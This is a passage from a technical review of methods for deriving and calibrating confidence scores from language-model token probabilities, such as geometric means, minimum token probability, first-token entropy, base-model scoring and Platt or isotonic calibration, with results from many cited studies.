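The combining rules differ mainly in how they treat one weak token among many strong ones. In this example, every token has a probability of 0.99 except where the column says otherwise:

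| Rule | 10 tokens, none weak | 10 tokens, one at 0.10 | 100 tokens, one at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.904 | 0.091 | 0.037 |
| Geometric mean | 0.990 | 0.787 | 0.968 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.990 | 0.901 | 0.981 |
| Minimum | 0.990 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Even when each token in a 100-token answer has probability 0.99, their product is only 0.366, so the product is best reserved for short answers in a fixed format.

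When many tokens are selected, the product of their probabilities can mainly reflect how many there are. Li and colleagues examined a method that selects the reasoning tokens most closely linked to the answer by the model's attention, then multiplies their probabilities. They replaced all these probabilities with a single constant for each model and dataset, so that only the number of selected tokens could affect the score. Calibration generally improved, so the particular probabilities were probably not what made the original method work.

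The geometric mean removes the direct penalty for length, but a single weak token affects it less in a longer output. In the table, the same weak token lowers the score to 0.787 in a short output but only to 0.968 in a long one.

The arithmetic mean is never lower than the geometric mean, and it depends little on how improbable the weak token is. If that token had a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.10, the geometric mean of the ten tokens would fall from 0.787 to 0.395, and the arithmetic mean from 0.901 to 0.891. In the comparison on school mathematics, the geometric mean over the full output had the lower ECE in 11 of 15 pairings, including all five on GSMHard. Ma and colleagues interpret this as evidence that occasional improbable steps indicate a wrong answer. That may be true, but every model was overconfident on GSMHard, so a rule that always gives lower numbers would have had the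 lower ECE there anyway.

The geometric mean depends on the average log-probability, so a few improbable tokens largely determine it. In the ten-token example, the weak token accounts for 96% of the code length. This may be why *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), which scores reasoning by the least probable 10% of its tokens, found almost the same rankings when it averaged the log-probabilities of all the tokens instead (a correlation of 0.983).

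Taking the minimum goes further and keeps only the token with the lowest probability. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends it for short numeric answers, where one wrong digit makes the whole number wrong, and warns that a mean or a product can hide an uncertain digit. A mean can, since four digits at probability 1 and one at 0.5 average 0.9. But the paper is wrong about the product, because a product of probabilities is never larger than its smallest factor. In this example it is 0.5, the same as the minimum.

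In running text, the least likely token often doesn't signal doubt about the answer. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a model that began a sentence with "At" (probability 0.252) rather than "After" (0.222) or "Now" (0.173). Nothing about the answer was in doubt at that point, but the minimum token probability for the whole output could be no higher than 0.252.

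The evidence on the minimum is mixed. In *Lowest Span Confidence*, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared the minimum with perplexity for four models on four question-answering datasets, and the minimum had the higher AUROC in 14 of the 16 model and dataset combinations. The order reversed on 899 longer responses from RAGTruth, which people had checked for factual errors. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.473 and the minimum had 0.428, both worse than chance.

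The grading method may have inflated the minimum's results on the question-answering sets. Its biggest advantages came on two sets of questions about a given passage or dialogue, where its AUROC for a Llama 2 model was 0.774 and 0.761, compared with 0.476 and 0.374 for perplexity. The answers were graded with ROUGE-L, and longer outputs tend to have a lower minimum, so these advantages could reflect the length effect that Santilli and colleagues warned about. The human labels on RAGTruth are not subject to this effect.

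Qiao and colleagues propose a compromise between perplexity and the minimum token probability. They average the token probabilities within each word, average the results over each pair of neighbouring words, and use the lowest pair as the score. A single improbable token then affects the score less, but an improbable phrase still lowers it. On RAGTruth this raised the AUROC to 0.587. On 847 open-ended responses from another human-labelled set it reached 0.596, against 0.573 for perplexity and 0.490 for the minimum. It was the best of the three methods on both sets, but it is still too weak to rely on for long text.

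### Probability margin and entropy

All the rules so far use only the probability of the token the model wrote. The probability margin and the entropy also use the probabilities of other candidate tokens.

The margin at one position is the probability of the most likely token minus that of the second most likely. If the top two candidates have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45, the margin is 0.05. If they have 0.50 and 0.05, it is 0.45. The token probability is 0.50 in both cases, so only the margin separates a near tie from a clear favourite. Entropy takes in the other candidates too:

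H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

It is zero if one candidate has all the probability, and highest if every candidate is equally likely.

Neither measure depends on which token the software picked. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.95 but sampling selected one with a probability of 0.01, both measures would still indicate high confidence, while the minimum would drop to 0.01. Both are also harder to obtain. Qiao and colleagues note that commercial services usually return, at most, the log-probabilities of the output, and entropy needs a long list of alternatives at each position.

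### The first token of a short answer

A direct answer to a factual question often commits itself at once, because the first token of a name rules out most other names. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, built a score on that single position. They skip spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", take the 100 most likely candidates for the first token with content, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute:

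first-token confidence = 1 − H / log 100

The result lies between 0 and 1, but it is not a probability. An even split between two candidates gives 0.85, and an even split between ten gives 0.50. A threshold of 0.8 is therefore less strict than it sounds, since it would accept answers where the model was evenly split between two names.

The test ran three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from PopQA, another set of factual questions. Each model wrote one answer per question by always picking the most likely token. The baselines sampled ten more answers per question and measured how many agreed with the first.

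| Score | Answers generated | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.820 |
| Agreement in meaning | 1 + 10 | 0.793 |
| Agreement of the full string | 1 + 10 | 0.791 |
| Agreement of the first word | 1 + 10 | 0.752 |
| Confidence stated in words | 1 | 0.700 |

First-token confidence had the highest AUROC in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, and was 0.002 behind stated confidence in the sixth. Its lead over agreement in meaning was statistically significant in just three of the six, so Gabriel and Wang claim only that it matches sampling. That is still useful, because it requires about one eleventh as much generation. The lead was wider on PopQA (0.875 against 0.839) than on TriviaQA (0.764 against 0.748), where answers are longer and more varied in wording.

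Answer length explains little of the result. Once Gabriel and Wang controlled for correctness, the correlation between the score and length was between −0.02 and −0.04 on PopQA, but it stayed at about −0.18 for two of the models on TriviaQA.

Gabriel and Wang did not compare their score with the product or geometric mean of the token probabilities in the same short answers, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from using entropy or the first token, and how much any decent token score would have provided. For some answers, the first token also settles little. "New" could begin New York or New Zealand, and the first token of a year may fix only the century. If the model goes wrong later in the name or date, the score will miss the error. It will also miss a false answer that the model strongly prefers from the first token on, as they acknowledge.

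### Token scores for code

For code, unit tests or a reference query can replace a word-overlap grader. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) scored code written by five commercial models from Google and OpenAI on 1,055 Python problems, 386 Java problems and 270 SQL queries. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models. "Negentropy" here is one minus the scaled entropy at a position, so a high value means confidence, as with the first-token score.

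| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.580–0.761 | 0.551–0.638 | 0.529–0.678 |
| Mean margin | 0.554–0.762 | 0.525–0.640 | 0.517–0.673 |
| Mean negentropy | 0.582–0.776 | 0.536–0.644 | 0.528–0.694 |
| Minimum probability | 0.705–0.783 | 0.599–0.705 | 0.602–0.679 |
| Minimum negentropy | 0.766–0.797 | 0.632–0.674 | 0.623–0.712 |

The minimum negentropy, the confidence at the most uncertain position in the program, was the best token score in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and language. The three averages did worst on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On its Python programs, the geometric mean had an AUROC of 0.580 and the minimum negentropy had 0.770. For GPT-4o-mini, the two were close, at 0.757 and 0.779.

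Dilution is a plausible cause, because much of a program is brackets, keywords and repeated variable names that the language makes nearly certain, while one wrong comparison sign can make the program fail every test. Bouchard and colleagues similarly suggest that SQL's strict syntax may keep token probabilities high whether or not the query is correct. Code also offers fewer harmless choices of wording than prose, which may explain why the minimum works better here, although programmers and models still choose names and write comments.

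The best token score reached an AUROC of only 0.71 on SQL and 0.67 to 0.71 on Java. Checking whether several sampled programs do the same thing gave the highest AUROC in 11 of the 15 combinations, but it takes much more computation.

### Windows of the reasoning

Between one token and the full output lies the option of scoring a stretch of it. The best-known version is DeepConf, from *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025). For each position it takes the k most likely candidates and averages their negative log-probabilities:

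token confidence = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ

This average looks like a code length, but a higher value means more confidence. If one candidate dominates, the others have tiny probabilities, so the average negative log-probability is high. DeepConf averages these values over a sliding window and keeps the lowest window, the windows in the lowest 10%, or only the final stretch of the reasoning. The idea is that a passage full of words such as "wait" and "however" marks where the reasoning goes off course, and a global average would hide it.

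Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested the lowest window on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, with 16 outputs for each of 500 mathematics problems and a window of 2,048 tokens. The AUROC compares right and wrong outputs to the same problem:

| Score | MATH500 (competition problems) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Shortest output first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
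| Lowest window, effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Choosing the shorter output worked at least as well as using the window score, which was no better than chance once the effect of length was removed. Length affects the score partly because confidence drifts slowly over thousands of tokens, so a longer output has more chances to reach a low point. As single MATH500 outputs grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, their lowest window score fell by 0.74 on average. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens to remove the slow drift, it fell by only 0.15.

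Shorter windows helped on MATH500, where the best reached 0.684, but not on GSM8K. Most GSM8K outputs were shorter than 2,048 tokens, so their "lowest window" was the mean over the whole output. The study covers one small model, and only 31 of the MATH500 problems had both right and wrong answers to compare.

Hesitation words are by themselves a weak sign that an output is wrong. Mallappa found that confidence drops sharply at "Wait" and recovers within about 50 tokens, in the same way in right and wrong outputs. On MATH500, wrong outputs contained only slightly more hesitation words, 6.7 per thousand tokens compared with 5.8 in right ones. Hwang and colleagues found a larger difference in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which gave "Wait" an average probability of 25.8% at the start of a paragraph in wrong solutions and 15.4% in right ones.

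Studies also disagree about whether the beginning or the rest of an output is more informative. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, had GPT-4o-mini argue for and against the merits of student essays while another model judged the arguments. In three of four cases, the best predictor of overall quality was the spread of log-probabilities over the first three tokens. In the fourth, it was the median log-probability over the full response. The correlations were modest, between 0.20 and 0.38, and each was the highest among many statistics tried, a selection that tends to exaggerate them. The study also measured judged quality, which is not the same as correctness.

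Ma and colleagues saw the reverse on GSM8K. The running average of token probabilities was the same at first for right and wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, because many of them open with similar phrases, and differed only as the solutions went on. This is compatible with the first-token result for trivia questions, since the first token of a name is already part of the answer, whereas a worked solution may open with "To solve this problem" whatever its final number is.

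## Fixing the prompt and the wording

The likelihood of a model's answer depends on the scoring context, meaning the text placed before the answer when someone reads its token probabilities. It also depends on which of several correct wordings the model used, and on how post-training and sampling settings have changed the probabilities.

### One answer in three contexts

Kim and Kang measured how the scoring context affects an answer's likelihood. They gave five open instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters questions from four datasets, which makes 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 questions each. The prompt asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct, both in one reply. Kim and Kang then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and computed the answer's length-normalised likelihood in three contexts. In the bare context, the prompt contained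 only the question and the word "Answer:", and the reply began with the answer itself. The second context moved "Answer:" to the start of the reply. The third used the original prompt, with a reply that began "Guess:".

| Scoring context | Mean token score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| "Answer:" moved into the reply | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

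Scoring the same answers in the prompt that produced them, rather than after a bare question, raised the mean score from 0.149 to 0.732 but hardly changed the average ECE. The mean score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings after a bare question and above accuracy in all 20 with the original prompt, and the errors were about equally large in the two contexts. The original prompt gave the lower ECE in 8 of the 10 settings where the model was right more than half the time, and in none of the settings where it was right less than half the time.

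AUROC rose in all 20 settings. A change of scale can't explain the rise, so the context changed how the answers ranked by confidence.

Most of the change came from the instruction. Adding a request for a guess "as short as possible" to the plain question raised the mean score from 0.185 to 0.562 and AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. Also asking for a probability raised the scores further but left the ranking about the same. The request for a short guess probably helped because chat models tend to answer a bare question in a sentence, so a name alone is an improbable opening whether or not it is correct. Kim and Kang don't attribute the effect to any one part of the prompt, because each edit's effect depends on the order of the edits.

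Larger models showed the same effect, with AUROC rising in every setting for Qwen models of 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters and a 14-billion-parameter Ministral. The effect was weaker in the base versions of the five original models, where AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 settings. However, these base models often didn't follow the requested format, so many of their answers had to be excluded.

An answer also scores higher with the prompt that produced it. Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers with a prompt that asked for a short guess and no probability, and about 60% of them differed from the first set. Where the two differed, the original answer scored 0.318 higher with the original prompt. After a bare question, the two sets scored almost the same. A threshold chosen for a model's own answers therefore does not carry over to answers from another prompt, another model or a person.

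No context is neutral, but the prompt that produced the answer is the sensible choice for a system that scores its own answers before giving them. It also gave the highest AUROC in the second set, 0.775, compared with 0.730 for the original prompt and 0.573 for a bare question. A usable report of a likelihood score includes that prompt in full, along with the text the chat format adds around it.

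Mistakenly scoring the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's answer can make the score look better than it is. With the original prompt, this raises AUROC from 0.757 to 0.783, but it requires an answer key, which nobody has when the system is in use.

### Stated confidence against token confidence

Many studies compare a model's token probabilities with the confidence it states in words to see which is the better guide. In Kim and Kang's test, stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.433 and an AUROC of 0.702. It ranked answers better than the token score computed after a bare question, but worse than the token score computed in the prompt that produced the answer. The better of the two measures changed between these contexts in 8 of the 20 settings under ECE and in 8 under AUROC, counting only cases where the 95% intervals excluded a tie in both contexts.

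This may explain some of the disagreement in the literature. Kim and Kang reviewed twelve published comparisons that used fifteen methods in total. The context was fully stated for eleven of those methods. Of the eleven, five used a prompt that asked for confidence and six used one that did not.

Recent studies still disagree about whether a model's stated confidence is better calibrated than its token probabilities. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets, four of them with free-form answers. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities in 13 of the 15 model-dataset combinations. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse on multiple-choice questions. Across 12 post-trained models on medical exam questions, ECE averaged 38.3 percentage points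 for stated confidence and 31.9 for the probability of the chosen option. Across seven models on mathematics questions, the averages were 52.2 and 26.4. The *SupportCal* prompt for stated confidence also asked for a new answer, so the two scores may not always refer to the same answer.

Task difficulty also affects how stated confidence compares with token confidence. On MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question, the five small models that Karmakar and Chatterjee tested were right only 16–29% of the time. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token confidence on the same questions. On easier tasks, stated and token confidence had similar calibration errors, and stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated. With one paraphrase of the prompt, a Mistral model gave a readable number for its confidence in fewer than 5% of its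 responses on three of the five datasets.

Kim and Kang then tested what stated confidence responds to. They wrote an answer into the model's reply and let the model add only the probability, without telling it where the answer came from. They did this for 12,540 pairs, each made up of the reference answer and a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. On average, the model gave the reference answer only 0.056 more confidence than the wrong one. It gave the reference answer less confidence in 22% of pairs and the same confidence in 46%.

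Even this small advantage depends on wording. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the models gave the main form 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative, although both are correct. When Kim and Kang supplied the alternative instead, the wrong answer received 0.019 more confidence than the correct one. Absurd answers did affect the models' confidence, which averaged 0.183 for answers taken from unrelated questions.

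On questions a model had answered wrongly, it assigned its own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer and about the same confidence as the correct answer. Stated confidence is therefore weakest at separating plausible errors from the truth, the distinction needed to find confidently wrong answers.

### Competition between wordings

A low likelihood score can mean that the model had many good ways to say the same thing, a problem Holtzman and colleagues named surface form competition.

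Suppose a model gives these probabilities for two questions:

| Question | Most likely string | Other wordings of it | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens when a clot blocks an artery to the heart? | "heart attack", 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| In what year was a minor treaty signed? | "1887", 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 |

The model gives the answer "heart attack" with probability 0.92, counting "a heart attack", "myocardial infarction" and similar strings, and the answer "1887" with probability 0.45. But the exact string "heart attack" takes 1.56 bits to encode, a probability of 0.34, while "1887" takes only 1.15 bits, so comparing single strings makes the year look like the more confident answer. A reader who withholds strings with a probability below 0.40 would discard "heart attack" and keep "1887".

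*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* measures the probability lost to other wordings. For each option, it subtracts the probability of the listed wording from the total probability of all wordings, then adds up the differences. For "heart attack", the difference is 0.92 − 0.34 = 0.58.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed to correct for how common each wording is in general. Their score divides the probability of an option after the question by its probability after a generic text for the same kind of task:

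score = P(option | question) / P(option | generic task text)

This reduces the advantage that common phrases have over rare ones when a model chooses from a list. But the result can exceed 1, so it can't be read as a confidence.

Extra detail also lowers the likelihood. *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2024) gives the example of a question about what Neil Armstrong did on July 20, 1969. A model might repeat the date and mention Buzz Aldrin before it gets to the Moon landing, and each of those tokens affects the score although they don't answer the question. The paper's method prompts the same model to judge whether the answer is correct, but ignores the verdict and uses only the attention weights from that step. These weights show how strongly the model's computation draws on each token of the answer, and the method uses them to compute a weighted average of the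 log-probabilities. Only some parts of the model attend to the relevant words, so the method uses 1,000 graded questions to pick the ten most useful parts. On three question-answering datasets, this ranked answers better than plain likelihood did.

For translation and summarisation, where many outputs are valid, Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, proposed two scores based on the 100 most likely outputs that a search procedure finds. One is the probability of the best output divided by that of the k-th best:

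ratio = p₁ / p_k

If four good translations have a probability of 0.24 each and the tenth output has 0.0004, then k = 10 gives a ratio of 600, even though the best output's probability is only 0.24. If all 100 outputs were equally likely, the ratio would be 1. The other score, tail thinness, rescales the 100 probabilities to add up to 1 and sums their squares. It is 1 if one output has all the probability and 0.01 if all 100 are equal. Four outputs that share the probability equally give 0.25, so tail thinness still penalises a model for having several good options, though less than for spreading probability aimlessly.

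Flores and colleagues tested both scores on nine datasets with two small models, BART and Flan-T5, and measured how closely each score's ranking of outputs matched the ranking from an automatic quality score. For BART's translations from German, the correlation was 0.028 for the average token probability and 0.653 for the ratio. For Flan-T5 on the same task, the average token probability did better, with 0.370 against 0.209 for the ratio. Neither new score did well on summaries of news articles. The paper reports correlations without their signs, so a score that tended to rank worse outputs higher would look just as good. Flan-T5 scored high on some Filipino translations even though it had failed to translate key terms, because a model can also concentrate its probability on a few bad outputs.

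### The option letter and the written answer

Multiple-choice questions don't necessarily avoid the problem, even though each option has one letter. Evaluators often compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the first position of the reply and take the most probable letter as the model's answer. But a chat model may not start with a letter. Suppose "The" has a probability of 0.90, "A" 0.05, "B" 0.03, and "C" and "D" 0.01 each. The evaluator would record A, with a confidence of 0.05, or of 0.50 after rescaling the four letter probabilities to add up to 1. These probabilities describe only the few replies that begin with a letter. The model will probably write a sentence instead, and that sentence may end with B.

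*My Answer is C* (2024) compared instruction-tuned models' first-token scores with their written answers and found that the first token "heavily misrepresents" them. The mismatch is most concerning on sensitive topics, where a model may refuse to answer in writing while one answer letter still scores highest. First-token scores also varied more with the prompt's format than written answers did, and favoured particular options more regardless of content. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were more robust to changes in the questions. The exception was a Mistral model whose first token usually matched its text, for which the two methods were about equally robust.

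The shortcut is safer when the prompt demands only a letter. In that format, Kim and Kang found that changing the scoring context moved the difference between stated and token ECE by 0.057 or less for four of their five models, but by up to 0.343 for Qwen3.5-9B. One can easily check whether a model follows the instruction by generating its full reply and comparing the stated choice with the top letter.

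If the model reasons first, an evaluator can add "Final answer:" after the reasoning and allow only a letter to follow. Karmakar and Chatterjee did this and recovered all the accuracy they had lost by reading the first character. The letter then agrees with the reasoning, but its probability is a poor guide to correctness because it saturates, as the probabilities of other answer tokens do after reasoning.

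A model's first token can reflect habits of phrasing. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) examined how models begin their solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. The instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most likely a probability of less than one in a million. Yet it solved the problems about as often when forced to start with the less likely tokens. In the base version, the probabilities were less concentrated and more closely related to correctness, since the share of correct solutions fell from 70% with the most likely first token to 55% with the twentieth.

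### What post-training does to the probabilities

The best-known plots of this change are in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report. On multiple-choice questions, they show the base model close to perfect calibration and the post-trained model visibly further away. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites the report as evidence that post-training harms calibration even when accuracy improves.

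Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* why base models tend to be calibrated. Suppose a model gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.70 on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering that probability to 0.60 and raising the others in proportion would shorten the average code length of the correct answers by about 0.03 bits. Pretraining minimises code length, so it should remove an error this simple, provided the model can tell in advance how likely it is to give each answer. The argument doesn't apply if the model has to work through a problem before it can tell. Training on rewards doesn't push the model towards accurate probabilities in this way.

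Their experiments fit this account. They sampled answers from models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets and measured confidence as the share of answers that had the most common meaning. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated in any of these answer styles.

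The effect on token probabilities can be large in newer models. The 12 post-trained models in Luo and colleagues' medical test, which include Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, had ECEs between 20.6 and 50.4 percentage points. Tan and colleagues tested the versions of Olmo2 released from each stage of training and found that every stage of post-training made calibration worse on trivia questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work that identifies instruction tuning and synthetic training data as the main causes.

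Post-training can also make a model more sensitive to phrasing. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that answers varied more across paraphrases of the same question in the chat version of Llama 2 than in the base version. This matches Kim and Kang's finding that context had a weaker effect on base models.

### Reading the score from the base model

If the base model is better calibrated, it can score answers that the post-trained model wrote. Tan and colleagues pass the question and the finished answer through the base model and average the probabilities it gives to the answer's tokens. No graded answers are necessary. The table shows the ECE on two of their datasets, TriviaQA and a set of questions that people had typed into Google:

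| Model | TriviaQA, own score | TriviaQA, base score | Google questions, own score | Google questions, base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.453 | 0.246 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.556 | 0.316 |
| Olmo2-7B | 0.212 | 0.027 | 0.440 | 0.230 |

The improvement is large, but with an ECE of 0.23 or more, the score still can't be read as the probability that an answer is correct. Part of the gain may come simply from lower confidence scores, and the Brier score improved less, from 0.209 to 0.172 for Llama on TriviaQA.

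Luo and colleagues instead divide the post-trained model's raw outputs by a constant, which spreads its probabilities more evenly over the options. They choose the constant that brings those probabilities closest to the base model's. An earlier version of this method chose the constant using only questions on which both models pick the same option. Luo and colleagues also include the other questions, with a lower weight that depends on how strongly the base model and other pretrained models support the post-trained model's choice. On the medical questions, average ECE fell from 31.9 points to 6.7 with the earlier method and 5.1 with theirs. The method needs a fixed list of options.

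The base model may not help with models that reason at length. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) evaluated reasoning models on mathematics and factual questions and found that confidence derived from base models was poorly calibrated. This agrees with Nakkiran and colleagues' result that base models lose their calibration when they reason step by step. Given a finished chain of reasoning, a base model can also predict the conclusion from the text, whether or not it is correct.

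### Sampling temperature

Temperature is a setting that makes sampling more or less adventurous. It changes each token's probability before the software picks one:

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ p_j^(1/T)

At T = 1 the model's probabilities stay as they are. For three candidates, other values have this effect:

| Temperature | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
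| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

As T approaches 0, the first candidate's probability approaches 1. Temperature can affect a likelihood score in two ways. It changes which tokens appear in the answer, since a low temperature makes unlikely ones rarer. And if the software reports probabilities after the adjustment, the same token scores 0.78 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.60 at 1. The token would pass a threshold of 0.7 in the first case and fail it in the second, so anyone comparing scores needs to know whether the reported probabilities are from before or after the adjustment.

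Sampling software also often discards unlikely candidates at each step and rescales the rest. Lin, Trivedi and Sun argue that multiplying the original probabilities still ranks the possible outputs correctly. This holds only if the discarded share is the same along every path. Suppose the software keeps the top two candidates at each step, and the first token is "a" with probability 0.5, "b" with 0.4 or something else with 0.1. After "a", two continuations have 0.5 each. After "b", one has 0.60, the next has 0.05, and many less likely ones share the rest. The most likely output starting with "a" has an original probability of 0.25, and the most likely starting with "b" has 0.24. After rescaling, the sampler produces the first 28% of the time and the second 41%. The original probabilities are still a reasonable score, but they describe the model before truncation, not how often the system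 gives each answer.

### Access to token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model can read all of these probabilities. For hosted models, access depends on the provider and the model. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, obtained the probabilities of option letters from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's API, and Bouchard and colleagues used token probabilities to score code from Google and OpenAI models. The flagship models of late 2026 may not return the same data, so the provider's current documentation for the exact model is the place to check.

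Which scores a user can compute depends on the kind of access they have to the model. Scoring an answer in the prompt that produced it requires only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. Rescaling option letters also requires the probabilities of the alternatives, and a service that lists only a few may leave some letters out. Scoring an existing answer in a different context requires a service that returns probabilities for text the user supplies. Scoring with the base model also requires access to that model, so it can't be done for closed models whose developers offer only the post-trained version.

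## Turning a score into a probability and a threshold

Answers with a raw score of 0.95 may be right 95% of the time or only 40% of the time. Graded answers can be used to estimate the actual rate, but only if they come from the same model, task, prompt and scoring method. A calibration map is a function fitted to these graded answers that converts a raw score into an estimated probability of being correct. It makes the score easier to interpret and a threshold easier to choose, but it doesn't make the score better at finding errors.

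### Three kinds of calibration map

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling first convert a score s to log-odds, logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)). The log-odds are 0 for a score of 0.50 and 2.94 for a score of 0.95. Temperature scaling divides them by a number T, and Platt scaling multiplies them by a slope a and adds a constant b. Both then convert the result back to a value between 0 and 1, using σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)):

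temperature scaling: g(s) = σ(logit(s) / T)

Platt scaling: g(s) = σ(a × logit(s) + b)

The usual way to fit T, or a and b, is to choose the values that give the lowest log loss on the graded answers. For example:

| Raw score | Temperature, T = 2 | Platt, a = 0.5 and b = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

A temperature above 1 moves every score towards 0.50 but never past it. If all the scores are above 0.50 and the model is right less than half the time, no temperature can calibrate them. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves this and demonstrates it on confidence that models stated in words. Gemma3-1B was right on 25.5% of a set of school science questions, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE only to 0.262, while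 Platt scaling, which can shift every score downwards, reduced it to 0.030.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy doesn't fall as the score rises. Suppose five answers, ordered from lowest to highest score, are graded 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. The third grade is lower than the second, so the method replaces both with their average, which gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. With more data, it repeats this until the values never fall, producing a step function. It can correct a curve of any rising shape, but here it assigns a probability of 1 from just two answers. According to *Probability calibration*, a guide from the widely used software library scikit-learn, isotonic regression does as well as Platt scaling or better with more than about 1,000 examples, but overfits more easily on small sets.

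Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that temperature scaling was often the best method for image classifiers. It has done less well on some language-model tasks. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found it generally ineffective for code revision, while Platt scaling and isotonic regression gave similar results to each other. Platt scaling is the safer default for a single score because it includes temperature scaling as the case b = 0. It can also use code length or perplexity instead of the log-odds.

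### Why a map leaves the ranking unchanged

A strictly increasing map from scores to probabilities keeps the answers in the same order. AUROC stays the same because it depends only on how right answers rank against wrong ones. The risk-coverage curve also stays the same, because any cut-off on the probability accepts the same answers as some cut-off on the raw score.

If a right answer and a wrong answer both have a raw score of 0.98, any function of the score alone will give them the same probability, such as 0.80, so it cannot separate them. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026), confidence scores on very hard biomedical questions had an AUROC of about 0.5. The best possible function for such scores would give every answer roughly the same probability.

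Some maps change the ranking, though rarely in a useful way. Isotonic regression creates ties, which leave fewer places to put a cut-off. In Shen's tests, it merged an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels into 5.3. A Platt map with a negative slope reverses the order. Ma and colleagues got a slope of −0.30 for a score based on asking a model whether its own answer was true. A negative slope is correct for code length, where a high value means uncertainty, but for a confidence score it suggests that the fit has gone wrong.

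Temperature scaling can also reorder answers to different questions if the score is the highest probability among several options after scaling. In an example from *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), the top options for two questions have probabilities of 0.576 and 0.512 at T = 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3. The order changes because how far the top option falls depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other options. Such reversals should affect very few inputs, according to the paper.

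### Calibration maps on mathematics problems

Ma and colleagues fitted maps for the scores they had compared on school mathematics. They used 700 to 7,473 graded problems per dataset and tested the maps on separate problems. The table shows the ECE of the arithmetic mean over answer tokens for two of their five models:

| Model | Dataset | Raw | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
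| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.080 | 0.056 |
| | GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.091 | 0.064 |
| | SVAMP | 0.169 | 0.084 | 0.020 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.044 | 0.019 |
| | GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.131 | 0.077 |
| | SVAMP | 0.057 | 0.043 | 0.035 |

Across all five models, isotonic regression reduced this ECE by 38–96% and temperature scaling by 20–85%. Temperature scaling did well on GSMHard even though Llama was right only 35% of the time. That would be impossible if it were applied to a finished score above 0.50, because the score would stay above 0.50. Ma and colleagues appear to have rescaled the model's predictions over its whole vocabulary instead, where a token's probability can fall far below 0.50.

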